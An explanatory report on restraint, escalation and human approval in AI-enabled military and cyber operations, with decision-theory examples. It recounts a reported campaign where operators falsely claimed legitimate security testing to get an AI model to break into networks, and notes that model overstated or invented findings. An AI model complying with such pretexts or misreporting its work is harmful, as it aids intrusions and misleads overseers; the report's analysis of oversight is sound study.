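# Restraint in AI-enabled military operations when an adversary's response is uncertain

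## What AI-enabled operations, escalation and restraint mean

An AI-enabled offensive operation is a physical or cyber attack in which armed forces use artificial intelligence to find or rank targets, propose plans, or carry out part of the attack. A commander with such an attack ready must decide whether to launch it, usually without knowing how the adversary will respond.

In a hypothetical case, two states are fighting a limited war along their border. One of them uses software to sift drone and satellite footage. The software has marked an object fifteen kilometres inside enemy territory as a mobile missile launcher, matched it with an aircraft that could reach it in twenty minutes, and put the pair at the top of a list. The colonel in charge must decide whether to destroy it. She does not know whether the enemy government would treat the loss as minor or as the start of a campaign against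 its whole missile force. She is also not quite sure that the object is a launcher.

### What the AI does

In the colonel's case, the AI recommends and a person decides. This kind of software is called a decision-support system. It gathers information and recommends targets or courses of action to a commander. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Computer-vision models scan live satellite and drone video and draw yellow boxes around possible targets. When a user selects a box, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. The officer at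 the screen may not make the final decision, because he or she can also pass the target up for further approval, as Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* notes.

Armies want such software largely to increase tempo, the rate at which a force completes cycles of finding, deciding and striking. CSIS quotes an assessment which found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 targeting staff in exercises in 2023 and 2024, matched the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many regard as the most efficient in American history.

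AI can also guide a weapon to a target that a person has chosen. Pilots fly Ukraine's small attack drones by video link, which Russian jamming tends to break in the last stretch of the flight. According to the Kyiv Independent, the pilot can click on a target while the picture still holds, and the drone keeps flying at that image after the connection falters, much as a digital camera's focus tracking follows a subject. Ukraine's longer-range drones navigate without satellites by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored imagery, then switch to autonomous control for the final approach, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

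In cyber operations AI can go further and act as an agent, a program that takes a goal and works out its own steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the clearest public case. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that intruders were using Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though that attribution is Anthropic's own. The operators chose the targets and told Claude, falsely, that they were testing defences for legitimate security firms. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of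 the tactical work. In one sequence it describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The campaign was espionage, and whether that counts as an offensive cyber operation depends on the definition. The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025) defines such operations by what they do to a network, such as manipulating, disrupting or destroying it, but the American military doctrine it quotes includes gaining access to an adversary's systems. The campaign is close enough to an offensive operation for this report's purposes, because an intruder who can copy a database can often wipe it as well.

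### Escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. This definition follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, published in 2008 by RAND, an American research organisation. Whether an act is escalation therefore depends largely on how the two sides see it. Another hundred bombs on the same sort of target may escalate nothing, while one missile of a new type may escalate a great deal if the enemy sees a line crossed. These lines, or thresholds, exist in the minds of the people fighting, so one side can cross a threshold without knowing it was there. Strategists speak of vertical escalation when the intensity rises (new weapons, new classes of target) and of horizontal escalation when the fighting spreads to new territory, though many acts are both.

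Deliberate escalation is escalation that somebody intends. In the First World War, Germany began to sink merchant ships without restriction, hoping to strangle the British war economy, but Britain fought on and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected. States also escalate deliberately to signal that worse will follow, as the United States did from 1965 by gradually intensifying its bombing of North Vietnam.

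Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but misjudges the effect on the other side. In late 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. American leaders considered whether this might bring China into the war and dismissed the possibility. China then entered the war, and two more years of attrition followed.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that nobody intended. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. One kind of escalation often sets off another, as this accident did when it led to deliberate replies.

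The colonel's strike could lead to any of the three kinds of escalation. It is deliberate if she knows that the enemy treats its missile force as untouchable and strikes anyway. It is inadvertent if she thinks of the launcher as one more vehicle, but the enemy's leaders conclude that she is stripping them of their means of retaliation. If the object in the picture was a fuel lorry full of refugees, the escalation is accidental even though she meant to fire, because *Dangerous Thresholds* counts strikes on misidentified targets as accidents. It also counts cases in which forces do on purpose what their leaders never wanted. An AI agent that strayed into a network outside its orders would seem to belong in this category too.

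CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has described how AI failures might contribute to accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation. An attack that relies on AI, or that interferes with the enemy's AI, could go wrong in unforeseen ways and cause accidental escalation. A badly trained system could give leaders false information and lead them to escalate inadvertently. Leaders who discover that someone has compromised an AI system they depend on might escalate deliberately if they believe that war is close. These scenarios are hypothetical, and they show that escalation could happen in these ways but not how likely it is.

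### In the loop, on the loop, and permission in advance

Military writers describe the place of people in such operations in relation to "the loop". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains that this term generally stands for a decision-making process. The colonel's strike can run in three ways.

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. For example, software might identify a launcher and propose an aircraft to strike it. A colonel then reviews the footage and approves or rejects the strike. If she is asleep or the line to her post is down, the strike does not go ahead.

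With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. At ten past two the software assigns the target to an armed drone circling nearby, and the colonel's screen shows that she has ninety seconds to cancel. If she is asleep this time, the drone strikes. The two arrangements can use the same software and the same officer but differ in what happens if she doesn't respond.

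Pre-delegation is permission given in advance to act, without further approval, when stated conditions hold. Here the colonel signed an order the evening before. It permits a strike on any launcher of this type, inside a certain square of the map, before dawn, provided that the software reports at least 95 percent confidence and no civilian vehicle stands within 200 metres. At ten past two the conditions hold, and the drone strikes. The colonel made her decision hours earlier, about launchers in general. The same order could go to a pilot or a gun crew, because pre-delegation determines when approval is given, not whether a person or a machine acts on it. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes a graded version in which a force could act immediately on high-confidence identifications, send medium-confidence ones to a human for review, and collect more information when confidence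 is low.

Suppose the enemy's foreign minister offered a ceasefire at two o'clock. A colonel in the loop who has heard the news can refuse to proceed. If she is on the loop, she has to realise that the news affects the operation counting down on her screen and halt it before the ninety seconds run out. Under pre-delegation, somebody has to remember that the order exists and withdraw it. Each of these is a veto point, a stage at which a named person can refuse or halt an operation. A formal veto point may still provide little restraint, for instance because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House raised this danger about American officers' review of targets in the war.

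Real systems fit these labels loosely. The Pentagon's definition of "in the loop", as given in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), requires only that an operator has selected the target. A missile that steers itself to a chosen tank therefore qualifies, and presumably so does the Ukrainian drone whose operator clicked on an image. A human is out of the loop when a weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention. A Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may have come close to this. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), citing a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone towards the station and that software on board then picked the specific object, probably propane tanks. Investigators inferred this in part from a computer and software in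 the wreckage.

The espionage campaign is even harder to classify. People were in the loop when they approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. Between those approvals they were barely on the loop, because Claude at its peak made several requests a second, faster than anyone could follow. The labels also have no legal authority. In July, Tan (2026) complained in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and states settled on the basic elements of a definition only in September, according to Outlook India.

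### Uncertainty about the enemy and about one's own system

The colonel is uncertain about the enemy, her own side's equipment and the people who run it. Tests on a range can reduce her doubts about the equipment, but not about what the enemy government wants.

An attacker may be uncertain about an adversary's aims, its thresholds and how it will interpret an attack. A threshold can stay hidden for decades. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War because UN forces were approaching the Yalu, the river on its border. Chinese records later suggested that Beijing's threshold was much further south, at the 38th parallel, where the war had begun. An adversary may also see an attack as more escalatory than the attacker intended. In Bosnia in 1995, NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defence target purely because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian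 Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation. Sometimes the response cannot be known in advance because, as *Dangerous Thresholds* points out, leaders themselves may not know how they would respond until the event happens.

Uncertainty about one's own system is doubt about whether it does what its users ordered and whether its reports are true. The intruders whom Anthropic caught using Claude had to check its claims, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as discoveries. The system also includes its human operators, who can make mistakes. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. Investigators concluded, in Kreps's account, that the ship's Aegis combat system had performed as designed and that its operators had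 misread ambiguous signals under stress.

It is hard to tell from outside how far the makers of military AI share such doubts, but a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, offers some evidence. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in service. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and a team that has identified a risk may be more careful than one that has not. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because without monitoring a fault may come to light only in combat.

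Uncertainty about the adversary mixes with uncertainty about the AI. CSET describes a dilemma in which leaders turn to AI to learn more about the battlefield and the adversary's intentions, but relying on it makes them uncertain about when the AI will fail. According to CSIS, a former Maven official has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. If the colonel asks such a model how the enemy will respond to losing a launcher, the answer may be wrong because the enemy is hard to read or because the model has malfunctioned, and she may be unable to tell which.

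### Restraint

Restraint is choosing to delay, limit or not launch an operation that one is able to carry out. A colonel who doesn't launch her drones because jamming has grounded them all is not showing restraint.

Refusal is only one form of restraint. She could wait an hour for a second look from another sensor, or for word on the ceasefire offer. She could destroy this launcher and spare the command post that controls it. An officer running a cyber operation could enter a power company's network and leave the power on. Even an operation that escalates a conflict can include such limits. When the United States began to bomb North Vietnam, it escalated the war but also put many constraints on the bombing, above all to avoid provoking China or the Soviet Union into intervening. Pre-delegation can include restraint too. The map square, the dawn deadline and the 200 metres in the colonel's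 order are all limits that she could have left out.

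## Who approves an operation and where it can be stopped

Suppose the colonel with the launcher on her screen serves in the American military. The decision to strike is only partly hers. Other people have already chosen the enemy, checked the evidence and limited what she may approve, and others can still cancel the strike after she approves it. In *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, Watson describes layers of review, coordination and authorisation between having a weapon and using it.

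A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officers, divides targeting into six phases. Commanders set objectives, develop and rank targets, analyse which weapons would work, decide and assign forces, carry out the strike, and assess the result. Legal and political checks take place throughout, not in a separate phase. When the target is a launcher that may drive off, all of this may have to happen within minutes.

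### Choosing and checking the target

An operation starts with an objective, such as stopping missile attacks on a port. Political leaders can refuse at this point, before anyone has picked a target. When NATO (2016) issued its targeting doctrine, the United States attached a reservation that its own forces target only adversaries named in an approved plan or order. Except in self-defence, the colonel therefore may not target the launcher unless such a plan or order names its owner. People decide that launchers matter, and targeting software searches for them without assessing that decision.

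Units and staff officers then nominate targets. AI is most visible at this step, because software such as Maven can mark more objects than a human staff could find. The people who compile the target list can refuse a nomination because the target contributes little to the objective, or because intelligence officers want to keep listening to its radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition of American targeting doctrine, also covers urgent strikes by one part of the force in another part's area. If the launcher is in the marines' area, the colonel has to coordinate with them.

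In the next step, vetting, intelligence agencies check the evidence. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*, the Joint Staff's manual for target development requires staff to document in an electronic folder why they believe that a building is, say, an arms cache and not a shop full of civilians. Agencies such as the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency can withhold their approval if the evidence is weak.

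AI is moving into this stage too. An unpublished April 2026 revision of the targeting doctrine, reviewed by Bloomberg News, would have AI compare data from several platforms to corroborate a target. Some targeting experts hope that software will also check targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Such a check might show that the supposed launcher is in a school car park. It would be less useful if both programs relied on the same misleading image.

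### Law and civilian harm

A military lawyer advises the colonel on whether the strike would be lawful, but she makes the decision. Watson lists the principles she must apply. Distinction means she may attack only military targets. Proportionality rules out a strike if she expects the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. She must also take feasible precautions, such as using a smaller bomb or striking when fewer civilians are nearby. Whether her decision is lawful depends on the information she had at the time, so it can be lawful even if the strike hits a lorry full of refugees.

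Applying the rule of proportionality requires an estimate of civilian harm. Planners look at what stands near the launcher, who is likely to be there at that hour and how far the blast would reach. A high estimate can stop or change the strike. Image-recognition software may help count the houses and vehicles nearby, but somebody still has to decide how many deaths would be too many. According to Bloomberg, the April revision contains new material on reducing civilian harm. It also leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

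### The expected reaction

The manual for target development requires commanders who select a target to say how they expect the adversary to react to losing it, Popular Science reports. The manual covers cyberspace as well as land, sea, air and space, according to Motherboard, so the question should also come up before an attack on a power company's network.

The manual's question about the enemy's response restrains staff more or less depending on how they read it. One officer could answer only that the enemy will hide its other launchers. Another could answer that the enemy may see the start of a campaign against its whole missile force and fire its remaining missiles. An officer who has just answered the manual's question about how damage to the target would affect the enemy's capabilities will probably give the first, narrower answer. The question about the enemy's response also doesn't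 set a level of expected retaliation at which the strike must stop.

A language model could help to write the answer, and the commander who reads the folder might not know that it had.

Some targets go through a separate review. A list of instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) includes a secret one on "sensitive target approval and review". A launcher that could carry nuclear warheads would presumably count as sensitive, and senior officials could presumably reject a strike on it for political reasons alone. The list also marks as secret the standing rules of engagement, which govern when the American military may use force. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often fear of escalation stops an American strike.

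### Approval, launch and abort

The proposal now goes to someone with the authority to approve it, who may be the colonel. Her superiors have usually limited what she can approve, for example by setting a maximum number of expected civilian deaths. Anything beyond those limits goes up the chain of command, sometimes as far as the Secretary of Defense or the President. Whoever decides can refuse for many reasons, such as weak evidence, a more important target for the aircraft, or a ceasefire offer that has just arrived.

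By this time the software has shaped the choice. Maven has ranked the aircraft that could make the strike, and Watson notes that algorithms increasingly determine which targets commanders see first and which courses of action look feasible. The colonel can reject every option on the screen, but she is less likely to think of one that isn't shown, such as watching the launcher for another day to see where it goes.

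The pilot or drone operator can still abort if a bus pulls up beside the launcher, and the colonel can recall the aircraft for as long as she has contact with it. The duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack that has become unlawful. An autonomous weapon takes over part of this job. Under the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), such a weapon must break off its attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot finish within the time and area that its commander intended. The directive also requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. If jamming has cut the link, the weapon can only break off, because the operator can neither give it input nor switch its functions off.

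Staff then assess the result. They can compare the adversary's reaction with the one they expected, and recommend stopping a series of strikes that is going badly.

### The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons

Most of Directive 3000.09 concerns decisions officials make long before a strike. Its best-known rule requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force. The rule does not specify a level, so a weapon could select and attack targets without a person approving each one, if a commander had exercised enough judgment about where, when and against what to release it. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who presented the revision in 2023, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Campaigners want the stronger standard of meaningful human control.

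Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. They are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before troops receive the weapon, it needs a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. If engineers later change the algorithms substantially, or commanders want to use the weapon against a very different set of targets, the officials must review it again.

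Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. An American version of Ukraine's small attack drone would probably be exempt because a person selects the target, as would a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a ship or a base while an operator supervises. Congress has also considered a provision, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, that would require the Secretary of Defense to give notice of waivers under the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

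The colonel's targeting software is probably exempt from the review, since the directive applies only to weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing this by counting software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The case seems strong, because unreliable software can send even a reliable drone to the wrong place.

The Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI cover decision-support software, but they have less force than a department instruction. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's review of ten AI projects, told reporters that the principles come from a memo instead. Four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, according to KJZZ. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and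 had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

Refusing has also become harder in at least one area, requests for equipment to shoot down drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on this equipment in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, and that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo concerns how fast troops get defensive systems and leaves the rules for using them unchanged, but it gives officials who have doubts about a system a new reason to approve it.

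### The April doctrine and the June memorandum

The Pentagon approved the April 2026 revision of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reports that the text describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and envisions a move to systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. This report calls that arrangement "on the loop". According to the doctrine, the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

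These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they are a forecast and do not authorise anyone to let an AI start attacks today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

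On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous-weapons directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The new version must respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The Pentagon does not seem to have published it. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive quietly, as it did the targeting doctrine. On the public record, the 2023 version still applies.

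Congress may also change the rules. A Senate panel has approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Some commanders are cautious too. AP reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but that humans must first be confident it will deliver violence only where they intend.

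The June memorandum also affects whether an AI company can stop an operation. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use it for any purpose the Pentagon deemed lawful, and the dispute went to court. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without federal approval. A company could still decline to sell its model, but without that approval it could not switch off a model troops depended on because it objected to the colonel's strike.

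Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command has so far changed little about who approves operations. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Military Times, 2026) reports that he announced it on 30 September 2026 to fix an acquisition system that lags behind technology. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a mission of building and sustaining unmanned forces, with a first operational capability due by 1 October 2027. The mission statement does not specify who would approve the command's strikes. A new combatant command needs a statute, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress does not act. Any change in who approves strikes might therefore come through an internal order.

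### Cyber operations

The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber capabilities, so an AI agent that breaks into networks needs no approval under it. Other rules govern the operation itself, including NSPM-13, a 2018 presidential memorandum that pre-delegated authority to approve cyber operations.

A second memorandum, which *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) dates to 12 August 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach by letting vetted American companies spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their systems on the government's behalf. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a programme director from the Justice Department and another from Homeland Security must review every proposed operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.

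The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum calls these "critical outcomes". The procedures must also provide for coordination with the State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which gives officials there a chance to object that an operation would disrupt one of theirs or damage relations with another country.

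A company that discovers its operation has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by reaching a computer in the United States, must stop, limit the damage to privacy and notify the government. It must also notify the government immediately if it comes to believe that an approved operation may lead to a critical outcome. A company that breaches its contract can lose a bond of at least $1 million.

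Under one definition, officials will assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless clear intelligence shows that it is. Many criminal hackers have unclear ties to a state. If those ties are real but unproven, an approved attack on a gang could hit people whom a foreign government regards as its own.

The memorandum contains no rules specific to AI agents. A director might approve an operation in writing, and an agent might then take thousands of steps that nobody individually reviewed. How much control the approval provides depends largely on how narrowly it defines the targets and permitted actions. The detailed procedures were due by 11 October. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticized the memorandum soon after its publication for lacking details that would determine whether the effort succeeded.

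In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026) suggests that governments authorise AI agents in advance to take some defensive actions, such as blocking connections, revoking passwords or isolating a machine, because an attack at machine speed leaves no time to ask for approval. An agent would need government authorisation to enter the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country. Baldoni also wants the companies that host agents to be able to suspend them when they misbehave. The June memorandum, by contrast, treats a company's ability to switch off a military AI as a danger to the troops.

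### China and NATO

There is much less public information about approval in other countries. Watson reports that Chinese strategists write of "intelligentized warfare", in which AI supports command, information processing and planning, and that they hope to act before an adversary can organise a response. This describes what China wants the software to do, but not which officer can refuse a target it recommends or when a decision must go to the political leadership. Watson argues that deterrence depends partly on adversaries understanding who decides and who has the authority to escalate. If so, the secrecy is itself dangerous.

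NATO members follow different rules. In a 2016 reservation, the United States objected to alliance doctrine that applied targeting to a range of actors and not only to adversaries. A NATO staff could therefore develop a target that American forces had no authority to engage. Such differences slow an alliance down, but they also give more governments a chance to refuse.

### Which rules ask about the adversary's response

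Among the public American rules, only the manual for target development plainly requires an estimate of how the adversary will react. The secret review of sensitive targets may require one too.

The 2023 directive's opening policy does mention adversaries, requiring tests to show that a weapon functions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. This means forecasting how enemy troops will try to jam or fool the weapon, not whether their government will retaliate. The directive's stated purpose is to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so it mainly guards against accidental escalation. The June memorandum likewise calls for AI that is lawful, reliable and controllable. The parts of the April doctrine that Bloomberg has reported concern human oversight, the law and harm to civilians.

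The August cyber memorandum comes closer to accounting for the adversary's response. Under its test, officials assess whether an operation would amount to an armed attack. Because international law allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack, they are also assessing, in part, whether the other side would have a legal ground to strike back. But the test classifies an operation by its effects, and governments sometimes retaliate for much less than an armed attack.

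The colonel's strike could pass every check on law and reliability and still escalate the war inadvertently.

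## How planners can choose when the response is uncertain

A commander who cannot rule out inadvertent escalation still has to decide whether to attack. Statisticians and economists have studied such choices since the 1940s and have several rules for making them. With the same information, a planner can attack under one rule and hold back under another.

### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. In the colonel's war, a general on her side has an AI agent inside the network that links the enemy's air-defence radars to its missile batteries. He can order a full launch, in which the agent disables the whole network, or a limited launch, in which it blinds only the radars along one stretch of the border. He can also wait and risk the enemy finding the agent and shutting it out.

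If the general attacks, the enemy might accept the damage and repair its network, retaliate in kind against his air defences, or escalate widely, for instance by firing missiles at his country's cities. He gives each outcome a score, with zero representing the current situation.

| | Enemy absorbs it | Enemy retaliates in kind | Enemy escalates widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 20 | −10 | −300 |
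| Limited launch | 10 | −5 | −100 |
| Waiting | −5 | −5 | −5 |

He puts the chance of retaliation in kind at 0.27. He doesn't know the chance of wide escalation, so he calls it q. That leaves a chance of 0.73 − q that the enemy absorbs the attack.

### Highest expected value

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value. Write u(a, s) for the payoff of action a when the enemy's response is s, and p(s) for the probability of that response. The expected value of an action is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability:

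EV(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s)

For the general's three options this gives:

- EV(full launch) = 20(0.73 − q) − 10(0.27) − 300q = 11.9 − 320q
- EV(limited launch) = 10(0.73 − q) − 5(0.27) − 100q = 5.95 − 110q
- EV(waiting) = −5

A full launch is best if q is below about 2.8 percent, and a limited launch is best if q is between about 2.8 and 10 percent. Above about 10 percent, he should wait. So if his intelligence staff revise their estimate from 2 percent to 11 percent, he should switch from a full launch to waiting, even though wide escalation is unlikely on both estimates.

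The scores matter as much as the probability. If he changes the score for wide escalation after a full launch from −300 to −600, the probability at which he should prefer the limited launch falls from 2.8 percent to about 1.2 percent. It is hard to see how anyone could show which score is right.

Another standard objection is that an average can be a poor guide to a single decision. At a q of 2 percent, a full launch has an expected value of 5.5. A general who could make the same choice hundreds of times would probably come out ahead, even with a catastrophe about once in every 50 attempts. But this general makes it only once, and his country has to live with the outcome.

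### Best worst case and smallest regret

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule for people who lack probabilities or distrust the ones they have. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, distinguished solutions that minimise average risk, which is the expected-value approach with losses in place of gains, from solutions that minimise the maximum risk. He had given the second approach a paper of its own five years earlier, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). When the scores are gains, the rule goes by the name of maximin. It is now in use across many disciplines, according to Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*. The planner finds the worst outcome of each action and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad:

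choose a to maximise min over s of u(a, s)

Under maximin, the general waits, because the worst outcome of waiting is −5, compared with −100 for a limited launch and −300 for a full one. He would wait even if q were one in a million, because the rule doesn't use q. This makes maximin usable when nobody can estimate q, but it also leads many people to find the rule too cautious. With q near zero, a full launch is worth 11.9 and waiting is worth −5, so he gives up nearly 17 units to avoid something that almost certainly won't happen.

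A third rule, usually credited to the statistician Leonard Savage, takes account of missed opportunities as well as disasters. Regret is the difference between what an action yields and what the best action would have yielded, given how the enemy in fact responded. The planner picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest:

choose a to minimise max over s of [max over b of u(b, s) − u(a, s)]

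If the enemy would have absorbed the attack, a full launch was the best choice. A general who waited has a regret of 25, because waiting scored −5 and a full launch would have scored 20. If the enemy would have escalated widely, waiting was the best choice, and a general who ordered a full launch has a regret of 295.

| Regret | Enemy absorbs it | Enemy retaliates in kind | Enemy escalates widely | Largest |
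|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch | 0 | 5 | 295 | 295 |
| Limited launch | 10 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| Waiting | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

So he waits under this rule too. The agreement between the two rules depends on waiting being cheap.

### The value of waiting for information

Waiting can also give the general time to learn more. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, studied a person who at every stage can either act or gather more information. A wrong action causes a loss, and so does each further observation. The person should keep gathering information only while the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the loss from gathering it.

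The most that information could be worth is the value of knowing the enemy's response for certain before choosing:

value of perfect information = Σ p(s) × max over a of u(a, s) − max over a of EV(a)

If q is 6 percent, the general's best option without further information is the limited launch, with an expected value of −0.65. If he knew the response in advance, he would order a full launch against an enemy who would absorb it, and gain 20. Against an enemy who would retaliate in either way, he would wait and lose only 5. His expected value would then be 0.67 × 20 − 0.27 × 5 − 0.06 × 5, or 11.75. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 12.4 units, more than half the gain from a completely successful attack.

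Real intelligence is worth less because it is sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent could spend a day reading the enemy's military messages and then report whether the leadership was preparing to escalate widely, and that it would catch 80 percent of real preparations and raise a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases. If the report contained no warning, the chance of wide escalation would fall from 6 percent to about 1.4 percent, and the general would order a full launch. If it contained a warning, the chance would rise to about 34 percent, and he would hold off. The expected value of the report is about 6 units. If the day's delay lowers the value of whatever he does next by 5 units, the report is just worth having.

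If the enemy's leaders have not made up their minds, some of what the general wants to know may not exist yet. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, call this kind of uncertainty irreducible. Someone who tosses a fair coin enough times can become very sure that heads comes up half the time, but will be no better at predicting the next toss. Probasco and colleagues include where an enemy will move in this category, and conclude that commanders who use AI decision-support systems must still exercise their own judgement. If no amount of listening can tell the general what the enemy will do, waiting loses him time and only somewhat improves his estimate of q.

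### When waiting is expensive

Now suppose that the general believes an enemy air attack is imminent and that disabling radars and batteries would disrupt it. The loss from waiting rises from 5 to 120 in every case, while the other scores stay the same.

Under both cautious rules, he now attacks. Maximin favors a limited launch because its worst outcome is −100, while waiting guarantees −120. Minimax regret also favors a limited launch, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 140 for waiting and 200 for a full launch. By expected value, he should never wait. A full launch is still best when q is below 2.8 percent, and a limited launch is best when q is higher. He also has less reason to wait for information. At a q of 6 percent, perfect knowledge would be worth only 6.7 units, and he would lose 120 by waiting for it.

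Between the two cases, the cautious rules give different results. Under minimax regret, the general switches from waiting to a limited launch once the loss from waiting exceeds 40, but under maximin he switches only when it exceeds 100. Staff who have agreed to "be cautious" could therefore still disagree about whether to wait when the loss would be 70.

Under minimax regret, removing an option that would not have been chosen can also change the choice between those that remain. Suppose waiting loses the general 42 points. With all three options on the list, his largest regret is 58 for a limited launch and 62 for waiting, so he chooses the limited launch. If the full launch is removed, waiting is no longer compared with the 20 points he might have won by it. The largest regret for waiting falls to 52, and he waits. A program that adds an extravagant plan to the list could therefore lead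 a commander who follows this rule to make a smaller attack instead of waiting.

Planners also have to guess the loss from waiting, because it depends on what the enemy will do. Suppose the general is unsure whether the air attack is coming. Waiting leads to a loss of 120 if it is and 5 if it isn't. At a q of 15 percent, he would ordinarily wait. But if he thinks there is more than about a 5 percent chance that the attack is coming, and that a limited launch would prevent it, the limited launch has the better expected value. His choice now depends on two small probabilities, neither of which he can measure. An officer who wants to attack can argue that q is low or that the threat is imminent, and either argument may be enough to justify the launch.

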